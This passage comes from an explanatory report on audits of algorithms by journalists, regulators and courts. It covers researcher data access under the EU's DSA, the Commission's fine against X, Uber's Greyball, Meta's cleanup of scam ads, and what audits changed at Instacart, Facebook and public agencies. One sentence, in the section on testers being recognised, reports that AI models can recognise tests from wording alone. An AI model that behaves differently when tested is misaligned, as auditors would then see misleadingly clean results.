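X has also tried to avoid having to prove its losses. In November 2024 it added a clause to its terms that sets damages at $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in breach of the terms, if they access more than a million in a day. Sky News's decoy study collected about 6,400 posts a day, well below that threshold, but a project that archived a whole election's posts might exceed it.

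Defending against even a weak claim costs money. California's law against retaliatory suits lets a successful defendant recover legal fees, but not every state has a comparable law. A freelance reporter may have to settle a case that a large newspaper could probably afford to fight to the end.

### Proposals to protect testers

In 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to add a "safe harbour" to its terms, an exception for public-interest journalism and research. Facebook didn't adopt the proposal, which would have let reporters create temporary research accounts and collect data automatically, provided they protected users' privacy and didn't sell or misuse the data.

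The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Senate, would have put such protection into law. Its sponsors published the first draft in December 2021, with a safe harbour for research and journalism that respected users' privacy. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 version became law. A company could withdraw a safe harbour in its own terms after an unwelcome story, but it could not withdraw one set by law. Neither kind would necessarily require a platform to leave a decoy account open, so reporters could be safe from lawsuits and still lose their data.

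### Two routes to data in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 provides one route for data that is already public and another for internal data.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Vetted access, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Posts, reactions and other information visible on the platform | Internal data, such as records of how a recommendation system behaved |
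| Who receives the application | The platform, if the researcher needs its tools | A national regulator |
| Link to a research organisation | Not required | Required |
| In effect | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |
| Permitted purpose | Research on "systemic risks" in the EU | Research on those risks and on measures against them |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights. Since these rights include freedom from discrimination, an audit of biased job ads could qualify. A small rental website wouldn't have to provide anything, because it isn't a very large platform.

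Under the vetted route, researchers apply to a regulator, which checks their independence, their security measures and whether they need the data. If it approves them, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would create a serious security risk or expose trade secrets. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. The Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) presents this as researchers' first access to much of the platforms' data.

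### Whether journalists qualify

A newsroom can't apply through the vetted route on its own. Applicants must belong to an independent scientific institution, have no commercial ties, and publish their results free of charge, according to Poland's communications regulator, UKE (*The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*, 2025). The publication requirement would be awkward for a newspaper with a paywall. Reporters can work with a university, whose researchers would apply and handle the data.

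Journalists have a better chance when they apply for public data. Marsh and Seiling highlight the Commission's view that a platform can't reject applicants just because they aren't affiliated with an institution. Applicants also don't have to live in the EU. But they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and use it only for research on systemic risks.

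Article 40 doesn't mention journalists, so whether they qualify depends largely on what "commercial interests" means. A non-profit newsroom that publishes a list of its donors would seem to qualify. A newspaper that sells subscriptions is a harder case, though it could reasonably argue that its reporters are independent of the company they are investigating, which is surely the point of the condition. A commercial newsroom that relies on this argument to scrape a platform is taking a legal risk until a regulator or court settles the question.

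### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. Pingen lists three breaches in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*: misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate library of ads and obstacles to research. The obstacles to research accounted for €40 million of the fine.

The details come from the full decision, which Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in January 2026 as evidence of censorship. For the first five months after the public-data rule took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7 percent of applications. X mentioned only three employees who handled them, all part-time. Some applications may have deserved rejection, but such a low acceptance rate with so few staff looks more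 like neglect than careful screening.

For audits, the most important part of the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) concerns scraping. X argued that it could require researchers to use its official programming interface, or API. The Commission answered that a contractual ban on independent collection directly contradicts Article 40(12). X admitted that its API didn't include everything visible on the site. The Commission also said that researchers need to probe recommendation systems, as decoy accounts do, and an API that only returns posts doesn't let them.

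X replied that allowing researchers to scrape would open the site to everybody, including commercial face-recognition companies. The Commission answered that X could exempt qualified researchers from the ban, keep it for everyone else, and still use technical checks to find scrapers who didn't qualify. X also feared losing customers who would otherwise pay for its API. That concern is reasonable for companies, but the exemption wouldn't cover them.

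Finally, X said that researchers could have asked for permission, but it had received no requests. The Commission took this as a sign that X's unclear process discouraged people from asking. That inference is weak, because researchers may also have preferred the API or scraped without telling X. The Commission argued more convincingly that the law entitles qualified researchers to public data without undue delay, so they don't need X's permission and X can't make them wait for it.

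The decision doesn't settle whether decoys are legal. It orders X to stop prohibiting scraping by qualified researchers, but gives less guidance on whether they may pose as invented users to see a feed. The order also applies only to "publicly accessible" data, a term the act doesn't define. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that the term should include anything a platform recommends to users. X could reply that a personalised feed behind a login is private, even if every post in it is public.

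### The position in late 2026

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X will make data access free for eligible researchers, process applications faster and remove the ban on these researchers scraping public data from its terms. It has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its arrangements for that audit. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X has to consider.

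X has promised not to forbid scraping in its contract, but Bekavac and Palmieri note that it could still use technical measures to block researchers. Marsh and Seiling expect that a blocked researcher would have to contact the platform and prove that she is eligible. If this took three weeks, it would be as bad as a refusal for a study of a two-week election campaign.

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend its position. The challenge doesn't automatically suspend X's obligations. But if X wins, researchers could lose the clearest official statement that the law protects scraping.

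Researchers have also gone to court to get data. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, first tried to get X's data for research on Germany's election in February 2025. A court ordered access, then lifted the order after a hearing in May. heise online's *Data access for researchers* reports that the judges agreed the group could rely on the DSA but found that its request was not urgent enough for an emergency order.

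The group tried again before Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 and won. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain that a Berlin appeals court ordered X on 17 February to provide public data through its API, without quotas, until 30 June. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) adds that the order took effect immediately and covered the reach of posts and how users responded to them. This gave the researchers almost eight weeks before the vote. The ruling is a useful precedent for other groups with lawyers, but it concerned access to official data rather than the use of decoys.

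In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok, like X, had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. A preliminary finding does not establish a breach.

### When the system recognises the tester

Uber obstructed tests without banning the testers. In late 2014 it was operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and inspectors tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. Some inspectors saw cars on the app that didn't exist, or had their rides cancelled. The New York Times revealed in March 2017 that Uber had caused this with a program called Greyball, which identified suspected officials and showed them a false version of the app.

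To spot officials, Uber drew a digital boundary around government offices and watched who kept opening and closing the app there, according to the newspaper. It also checked whether a credit card came from an institution such as a police credit union. Because inspectors often bought cheap phones for their tests, employees went to shops to find the device numbers of the cheapest models. Portland's transport bureau later found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from the bureau's inspectors in two weeks.

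Uber said it used Greyball against people who broke its terms, including competitors and people who wanted to harm drivers. Drivers faced threats in some cities, so hiding their locations from attackers was sensible, but that doesn't explain why Uber also used the program against city inspectors. Within a week of the story, Uber said it would stop using Greyball against local regulators.

Detection affects what a reporter can conclude from a test. Suppose a platform approves 30 percent of illegal ads from ordinary advertisers but none from an advertiser it recognises as a tester. The reporter will then measure:

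Observed approval rate = true approval rate × (1 − share of testers recognised)

If the platform recognises 80 percent of testers and rejects them all, the reporter will see an approval rate of 6 percent instead of 30. A problem found this way is still good evidence, since a company has no reason to fake a failure for testers, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that ordinary users are safe.

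A comparison between groups may still be valid if the platform recognises and rejects the same share of each group's test accounts. If that share is 80 percent, a reporter would measure true approval rates of 30 and 15 percent as 6 and 3 percent, and the first would still be twice the second. But suppose the true rate is 30 percent for both groups, and the platform recognises 80 percent of one group's accounts and 40 percent of the other's. The reporter would then measure 6 and 18 percent and report a bias that doesn't exist.

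Reporters can check whether a platform recognises decoys by comparing their results with those of a few real users who have old accounts, their own phones and ordinary payment cards. A large difference doesn't prove that the platform is hiding something, because the real users' longer account histories could also explain it, but it's a good reason not to rely on the decoys. AI models can also recognise tests from the wording alone, as they did when Vohra and Ravikiran gave them lists of otherwise identical applicants.

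### Cleaning up what reporters search for

A company can influence an audit without identifying the auditors if it knows where they look. In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam ads in Japan, many of which used celebrities' names. Meta feared regulators would force it to verify every advertiser. Its staff knew regulators checked for scams in its public ad library, so they worked out which keywords and celebrity names people searched for most. They then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent.

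According to Reuters, the documents described the aim as making such ads hard for regulators, investigators and journalists to find, and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Meta answered that removing scams from the library also removes them from its platforms. This is true, and it benefited people who would have seen those ads. But the searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere.

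In an invented example, a library holds 10,000 ads, of which 1,000 are scams. A reporter's usual search terms bring up 500 ads, including 100 scams. The company deletes 90 of those 100. The share of scams falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent in the reporter's results, but only from 10 percent to 9.2 percent across the whole library.

A reporter can make this harder by drawing a random sample of ads, if the library allows it, instead of searching for famous names. She can also keep some search terms secret and use them only once. Better still, she could ask volunteers to share the ads they see, the method Facebook stopped in 2021.

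## What the audits changed and what they could not reach

A change that follows an audit may have another cause. On 18 December 2025, nine days after Consumer Reports and its partners published their test of grocery prices, Instacart agreed to refund customers $60 million to settle an unrelated case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection regulator, had accused Instacart of advertising free delivery that wasn't free and signing people up for a paid membership without clear consent. The FTC said that hundreds of thousands of people had paid membership fees without getting benefits or refunds.

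Crediting an audit with a change means guessing what the operator would have done without it. The evidence is strongest when an operator or regulator acts soon after the audit and refers to its findings. It is weaker if the operator had already planned the change, or if a lawsuit or new law was also pressing the operator to make it.

### Thirteen days at Instacart

The link between audit and change is clearest for Instacart's price tests. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that the findings came out on 9 December and that, within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had sent formal letters to Instacart or the FTC. On 22 December Instacart said it would immediately end retailers' price experiments on its platform, and acknowledged that charging different prices for the same item at the same store had "missed the mark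 for some customers".

Congress and the regulator may have worried the company more than the article did, but both were reacting to the article. A letter to the FTC's chairman, published by the Office of Senator Klobuchar (2025), repeats the study's findings on sliced turkey, cornflakes and peanut butter. The FTC also sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information, according to a Reuters report cited in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart’s AI-led pricing tool* (Vimal, 2025).

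Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test promotions and discounts. Suppose a random half of shoppers get a $5 box of crackers for $4.50. Shops have always handed out coupons unevenly, and people may mind a visible discount less than a hidden price, but the other half of shoppers still pay 50 cents more, just as they would in a test of those two prices.

The Instacart audit's contribution to later laws is harder to judge, but it was probably one influence among many. Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill against individualised pricing on the day the findings came out, so he had presumably been working on it already. New York's law requiring companies to disclose such pricing had taken effect a month earlier. A Pennsylvania state senator did cite the investigation when he announced a similar bill. New Jersey banned surveillance pricing in July 2026, according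 to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). A Maryland law on personalised grocery prices took effect on 1 October, as Ceryanek reports in *Two new Maryland laws take effect, targeting grocery pricing*. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026, according to Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share...*.

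Some of these measures also target the use of personal data to set prices, but the volunteers showed only that Instacart's prices varied. A law against using personal data might not stop a company from assigning prices at random, which is what Instacart said it did. Maryland's law appears broader. CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores* describes it as also prohibiting dynamic and real-time pricing.

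The FTC may eventually find out how Instacart assigned its prices. On 28 October 2026 it announced orders requiring Instacart, Target, Uber, Lyft and five other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, explains that each company has 45 days from receiving its order, so the first answers are due around mid-December. The commission can ask a federal court to compel any company that fails to supply the information. The orders are part of a market study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. In a separate notice on delivery fees, the FTC comes closer to what the volunteers found by asking whether grocery platforms tell customers that other people may see different prices for the same item.

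### Facebook's repeated repairs

Facebook took much longer to change. ProPublica's housing ads grew out of a tool that showed people how Facebook had categorised them. Its builder, Surya Mattu, had noticed that Facebook put him and a colleague in its "African American" group, although neither was Black. After ProPublica released the tool in 2016, a civil rights lawyer called the reporter Julia Angwin to explain that advertisers could use such categories to break anti-discrimination law.

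Angwin describes what happened next in The Markup's *Facebook Quietly Ends Racial Ad Profiling* (2020). Facebook first said that advertisers were responsible for obeying the law. It then promised to disable the categories for housing, job and credit ads, but failed ProPublica's retest a year later. In 2019 it settled several lawsuits and pledged that advertisers could no longer exclude people from such ads by sex, age or "multicultural affinity", its new name for the racial categories. But it kept the categories for other kinds of advertising. In 2020 The Markup found a job ad from a Wisconsin health-care agency aimed at people under 55 in the African American category. A week after The Markup asked about the ad, Facebook removed the categories altogether.

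Facebook described the removal as simplifying its options. Angwin suggests the company may have been admitting it couldn't prevent misuse, though she led some of the earlier tests and has a stake in their success. A Facebook employee said he had fought for three years to remove the category, so the decision was probably well advanced before the Wisconsin ad turned up. His fight would then have begun around 2017, the year of the failed retest, so the earlier stories may have mattered more than the last one.

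The US Justice Department's June 2022 settlement with Meta went further. For housing ads, Meta agreed to stop using a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce racial gaps in who sees the ads, and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act. A federal court supervised the agreement until June 2026, and the consultancy Guidehouse served as independent reviewer.

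Birhane and colleagues count this settlement among the actions that ProPublica's and The Markup's audits directly inspired. That seems generous, because the case was partly about how Facebook's own software chose an ad's audience, which ProPublica's test ads couldn't show. Academic researchers showed in 2019 that the software skewed who saw housing and job ads even when the advertiser asked for a broad audience. The reporters drew attention to the problem, but other people supplied the evidence for much of what Meta agreed to fix.

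### A withdrawal in Sweden and an earlier one in Rotterdam

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency stopped using its fraud model within a year of the November 2024 story about it. The findings prompted the country's data protection authority, IMY, to begin an inspection in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency withdrew the model during the inspection, and IMY closed the case that November, reasoning that any risks had ended with the model's use.

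The agency said it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the European Union's AI Act. It said it had no plans to bring the model back because employers now send it data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate.

That is plausible, since the AI Act sets strict rules for public bodies that use AI to decide on benefits. But the agency had used the system since 2013, and kept using it after the supervisory body ISF criticised one of its models in 2018. The audit probably sped up the withdrawal by getting IMY involved, though the new law might have forced a review anyway.

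IMY closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. A parent whose payments stopped during a mistaken investigation therefore can't cite a decision by the regulator, and the agency that used the model could build another without knowing what IMY would have objected to.

Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, the year the city's Court of Audit, an independent watchdog, warned that it could produce biased results. Reporters published their audit in March 2023, so their published findings can't have caused the suspension. The findings did give residents a far more detailed account of how the model had scored them than the city had provided, and anyone planning a similar system can now read what went wrong with this one.

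### Kenya since May 2026

Kenya's government has kept its formula for predicting income. Bosire reports that when the Social Health Authority answered the audit in May, it promised easier appeals. It also pointed to a scheme that lets informal workers pay in instalments, which makes an excessive premium easier to pay but doesn't reduce it.

The authority probably learned little from the audit. Consultants had warned it before the launch, and *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026) quotes documents that recommended "focusing on risk management in the short term" over improving the model's accuracy. If the authority launched the model despite such warnings, reporting the same problem publicly will change little unless voters or politicians take it up.

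In July President William Ruto announced a plan to abandon means-tested university funding. allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026) reports that Senator Boni Khalwale urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and restore the old fund. But in late November the means test was still setting premiums for households without a salary, according to allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. Ruto had just told parliament that 33.7 million people were registered with the Social Health Authority.

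Far fewer people pay. At the end of March 2026 the authority counted 16.81 million principal members, who are registered in their own right and not as dependants. About 12.6 million were in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector, but only 4.78 million members were actively contributing. If all the formal members were paying, since employers deduct contributions from salaries, then only about 600,000 informal members were, or about one in 20. The true number could be higher, since the authority hasn't published a breakdown.

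Low payment doesn't prove that the premiums are too high, because healthy people may put off paying until they need treatment. The figures also predate the audit, but they provide a useful baseline. If the authority corrects its overestimates for poor households, more informal workers ought to start paying, and an outsider could check whether they do.

### Is journalism really the most effective kind of audit?

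In their 2024 review, Birhane and colleagues ranked journalists' audits as having more impact than those of academics, regulators, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. One of their examples is an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients and went out of use after an investigation. Such cases show that reporters can bring about change, but the ranking is less certain.

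The researchers looked for documented effects in the audit reports themselves or in related news stories. This favours journalism, because a newsroom has good reason to publicise a law that changed after its story but little reason to report that an agency ignored it. The researchers also counted many kinds of impact, including press coverage of a neglected harm, which a newspaper's audit gets automatically.

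A list of successes also leaves out the audits that changed nothing, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Suppose newsrooms publish 40 audits and 6 lead to a change, while campaign groups publish 10 and 3 lead to a change. The newsrooms would have twice as many successes, but their success rate would be 15 percent, compared with 30 percent for the campaign groups. Birhane and colleagues had no comparable count of failures, and the two newsrooms they studied, ProPublica and The Markup, have more staff and readers for this work than a typical local paper.

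Some of the campaign groups' results were also more decisive. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court injunction that stopped algorithmic cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities. The British legal non-profit Foxglove helped reverse the grades an algorithm had given school-leavers. It is hard to say whether one cancelled algorithm in Idaho counts for more than a new policy at Facebook, and the review has no common scale for comparing them.

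Its more useful finding may be that specific audits have more effect. An audit that names a target and a practice gives the operator something definite to fix. Instacart, for example, could end its price tests with one announcement. ProPublica's COMPAS audit also named its target, but no single setting would have satisfied everyone, because the available measures of fairness conflict with one another. The audit transformed academic research, but Wisconsin's prisons still use COMPAS.

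### Time, money and the next version

Audits are slow. The Swedish reporters spent three years on requests, and Civio has pursued BOSCO's code for more than seven years. The Kenyan investigation, which had five reporters on the byline, took nine months from the first request to publication. Calendar time overstates the work, because reporters do other things while they wait. But if three people each spend a third of their time on an audit for 18 months, the audit takes 18 months of one person's full-time work. Few local newsrooms could afford that for a story that may never be published.

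Grants fill part of the gap. Consumer Reports credits the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other funders with supporting its work on pricing and technology. Grants let newsrooms take on investigations that advertising or subscriptions wouldn't cover, but they can also steer newsrooms towards subjects funders care about. Newsrooms can probably find funding for a first audit more easily than for a third repeat of it.

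Repeat audits matter because operators change their systems. The Swedish data were seven years old when the reporters published. An operator can always reply that it has since retrained its model, and a reporter can't check that without doing a new audit. Journalists checked Facebook's promises a second and third time largely because a few of them kept working on the subject. By 2020 Angwin, Mattu and their colleague Maddy Varner had moved from ProPublica to The Markup.

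A disclosure law makes an audit easier to repeat. Researchers who re-examined Atlanta's home loans after Dedman's series could use the expanded federal data without having to persuade the banks to help.

### A hiring model beyond both methods

Reporters cannot audit some systems, however much time they have. Suppose a large private employer has built its own model to score job applicants. It has no public contracts, so reporters have no agency to send a records request to. Before scoring applicants, it checks their identity documents and confirms their past jobs with former employers. An invented applicant fails these checks, so the reporter learns nothing about how the model scores people.

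Real volunteers would pass, but they can't be identical except for race or sex. The reporter would have to compare averages across many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between two groups' interview rates, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p × (1 − p) / gap²

Here p is the average interview rate of the two groups. If the employer interviews 30 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other, p is 0.275 and the gap is 0.05, so n is about 1,250 per group. The reporter would need about 2,500 qualified people to apply for the same kind of job at one company. If the rates were 40 and 20 percent, about 80 people in each group would be enough, and a determined newsroom might manage that. Even then, the test would show only an unequal outcome, and the employer could answer that the groups differed in experience.

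A bank's credit model is similar because it scores a verified person's borrowing history. Reporters have a better chance when an employer buys its software. They may be able to open a customer account with the vendor and test the product, as Privacy International did, or request records from a public university that uses it. When a company builds its own model and doesn't share it, reporters mostly depend on a leak, a former employee who is willing to talk, or a lawsuit.

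| | Reporter | Regulator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a private model and its records | Only through a leak or with consent | Can demand them within its legal remit | Can make the parties to a case disclose them |
| Change or stop the system | No | Sometimes, by order or settlement | Yes, by injunction |
| Check again later | If the newsroom can pay | Can require regular reports | Can supervise a settlement for years |
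| Choose what to examine | Freely | Within its remit and budget | Only what someone brings before it |

In a lawsuit, each side has to give the other relevant documents, which can include internal tests that no reporter could request. Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been rejected every time. Workday denies the claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in California provisionally let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States. This route depends on someone suing, and rejected applicants seldom know that a model scored them. Judges also often let companies keep trade secrets under seal, so the public may never see the error rates that the lawyers argued about.

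Regulators can act without a plaintiff, but they have to be willing to. In January 2025, the FTC published early findings on personalised pricing, based on information from companies that sell pricing tools. Durbin reports that the agency's next chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the report was rushed and that the FTC should have asked the businesses that set the prices. The FTC issued orders to those businesses 21 months later.

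Even a regulator with a lender's complete files may not be able to calculate error rates by race. US rules generally bar lenders from recording an applicant's race for loans other than mortgages, so investigators have had to estimate it from surnames and addresses.
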